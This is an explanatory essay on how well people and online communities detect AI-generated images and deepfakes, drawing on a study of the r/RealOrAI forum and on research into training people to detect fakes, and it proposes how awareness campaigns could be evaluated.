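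Private life is harder, because either mistake can badly hurt someone. Rayo's *Criminals using AI deepfakes of celebrities to scam people* quotes a detective at Thames Valley Police who tells people using dating sites to assume that somebody is fake until they have met. This is sensible advice for protecting money, and an honest match needs only some patience, but it would be a terrible rule for a recording of abuse. *Managing Allegations Involving Suspected Deepfake Content* (2026) is British guidance for organisations that work with children, on what to do when the evidence against a member of staff may be a deepfake. An employer who accepts a fake may end an innocent person's career, and one who dismisses a real video may leave a child in danger. Somebody has to investigate, because neither trust nor suspicion is enough to settle whether the video is real.

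### Judging pictures together

People can ask others instead of relying on their own eye. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members discuss whether pictures, videos and recordings are AI-generated. Some posters already know the answer and challenge the others to guess. After 12 hours, a program summarises which way the discussion leans and asks the poster for the answer.

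The community was right about 72.3% of the 285 challenge posts with a known answer. The results for single comments that gave a reason are in the table too (their rates follow from the published precision and recall):

| | AI posts called AI | Real posts called AI | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single comments with a reason | 78% | about 45% | 66% | 0.90 | −0.32 |
| Whole discussion | 79.8% | 33.1% | 72.3% | 1.27 | −0.20 |

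Discussion led to about as many fakes being caught as when people commented singly, but fewer real posts were wrongly called fake. The comparison is rough, because posts with many comments count many times in the first row and only once in the second. The published figures imply that only about half of the single commenters' comments were on real posts, so always answering "real" would have scored about 51%. Elmas puts the score for that strategy at 69%, and single commenters below it.

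Discussion can't remove a mistake that most people share. On the 20 posts with exactly three reasoned comments, the majority was wrong 11 times, and nine of those were real posts that it called AI. With four or more comments, the majority was right 85% of the time, though there were only 27 such posts. Dunn and colleagues similarly found that pooling answers about faces helped super-recognisers but not ordinary volunteers.

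The community also grew more suspicious over the year. The odds that it would call a real post AI rose by about 16% a month. The odds that it would catch an AI post rose by about 14% a month, just short of statistical significance, and overall accuracy did not reliably change. A shift in c would produce this pattern. Better generators alone can't explain it, since they should have made AI posts harder to catch, but members may have started posting stranger photographs. A year of practice, with the answers published, doesn't seem to have made the community as a whole better at telling real posts from AI ones.

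About 70% of reasoned comments pointed to something visible or audible, such as a hand or a shadow. Only 3.9% involved checking where the item came from, for instance with a reverse image search. Of the commenters who checked, 32% concluded that the item was AI, compared with 53% of all commenters. Checking was therefore mostly associated with recognizing real items as real, whereas lists of flaws tended to have the opposite effect in the training experiments. The forum's rules forbid giving away the answer to a challenge, so people probably check more often elsewhere.

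Source checks appeared in 20.6% of the program's summaries of whole discussions, compared with 3.9% of single comments. Elmas takes this as a sign that groups filter out weak evidence and keep the strong. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because at the single-comment rate, about 21% of discussions with six comments will contain at least one check. A group needs only one member who looks up the source, but that member must be right. Elmas warns that a convincing but mistaken source could sway a discussion just as easily.

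Elmas also reports a mismatch between the community's confidence and its accuracy, but no member rated their confidence. The main evidence is that the discussion leaned the wrong way on about a quarter of the posts, which is roughly the error rate and doesn't show how sure members were.

### Teaching people to look or to check

The case for teaching people to detect synthetic media is stronger than it was a few years ago. Trainees in a study by Dawel and colleagues doubled their score on StyleGAN3 faces, and a half-hour lesson made intelligence analysts better at judging pictures without making them doubt more real photographs. Inspecting a picture is also quick, and many pictures have no source that an ordinary person could trace. Age UK notes that searching for a dating profile's photo turns up nothing if AI made it.

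But those lessons took much more effort than reading a leaflet and may not work for other generators. A printed list of flaws also goes out of date without its readers knowing, as happened with the head-turn test. This is manageable for moderators or analysts, who judge pictures all day and can take a new course every few months, but mostly not for the public.

Teaching people to distrust their own eyes stays useful for longer because it doesn't depend on the generator, but people may hear "you can't tell" as "it's probably fake". People who know they can't tell should be about as unsure of a "fake" verdict as of a "real" one, and should rely on other evidence, whereas those who think most things are fake have only lowered their threshold for calling something fake. Oak's lesson and Age UK's guide mostly avoid this problem by giving people something else to do, such as asking an adult or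 calling back, but Surrey's slogan alone does not.

Nobody will check 1,000 pictures, so checking works best when the situation triggers it. Age UK advises readers to judge the request rather than how polished a message looks. Suppose that 25 of the 1,000 items above come with a request for money or personal details, and that 15 of those are synthetic. Someone who checks all 25 will probably catch all 15 without any skill at spotting fakes, though ten of the checks will be on real items. The trained viewer in the table caught 14 fakes and doubted 294 real pictures. This rule misses the five fakes that come without a request, which might include a false news picture, so it is a better defence against fraud than against disinformation.

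Other people can help even if they are no better at spotting fakes. The detective quoted by Rayo recommends that people let a trusted friend follow their online dating, because fraudsters try to isolate their victims. The friend, who isn't in love, may notice that a person who can never meet keeps asking for money.

### What an evaluation should record

Campaigns could find out fairly cheaply whether they work. They would need to assign people at random to see the material or not, then test both groups on the same mixture of real and synthetic items. A useful evaluation would record the following:

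| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hits and false alarms, with d′ and c | More suspicion looks like more skill, as with Bray and colleagues' familiarisation group |
| Certainty after each answer, as a percentage with 50% marked "guess" | Nobody can tell whether confidence matches accuracy, or whether people know which answers to doubt |
| Expected score before and after the test | A general belief such as "I can spot deepfakes" has no accuracy rate to compare it with |
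| A second test weeks later, with new items | A short-lived gain looks permanent, as the one from Geissler and colleagues' descriptions of flaws would have |
| Items from generators that the lesson did not use | People may have learned one program's habits, like the expert reader whom o1-pro fooled |
| Whether people check a source or call back | A campaign that changes behaviour but not detection looks like a failure |

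Xue and colleagues recorded the first three, along with people's estimated rank, in a session of about 13 minutes. Marking 50% as a guess would have made participants' certainty ratings easier to interpret. A campaign whose main advice is to call back should put most weight on the last row, and could test it by sending volunteers a staged request some weeks after they sign up.

Microsoft could do much of this with its existing quiz, which already shows both real and synthetic pictures and which about 12,500 people completed in a single week. The quiz would need to ask for a predicted score at the start and a percentage after each picture, and show a short lesson first to a randomly chosen half of the players. A week of responses would then be enough to measure the lesson's effect on d′, c and calibration. Fifteen pictures are too few to judge one player, but thousands of players would give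 a precise average for each group.
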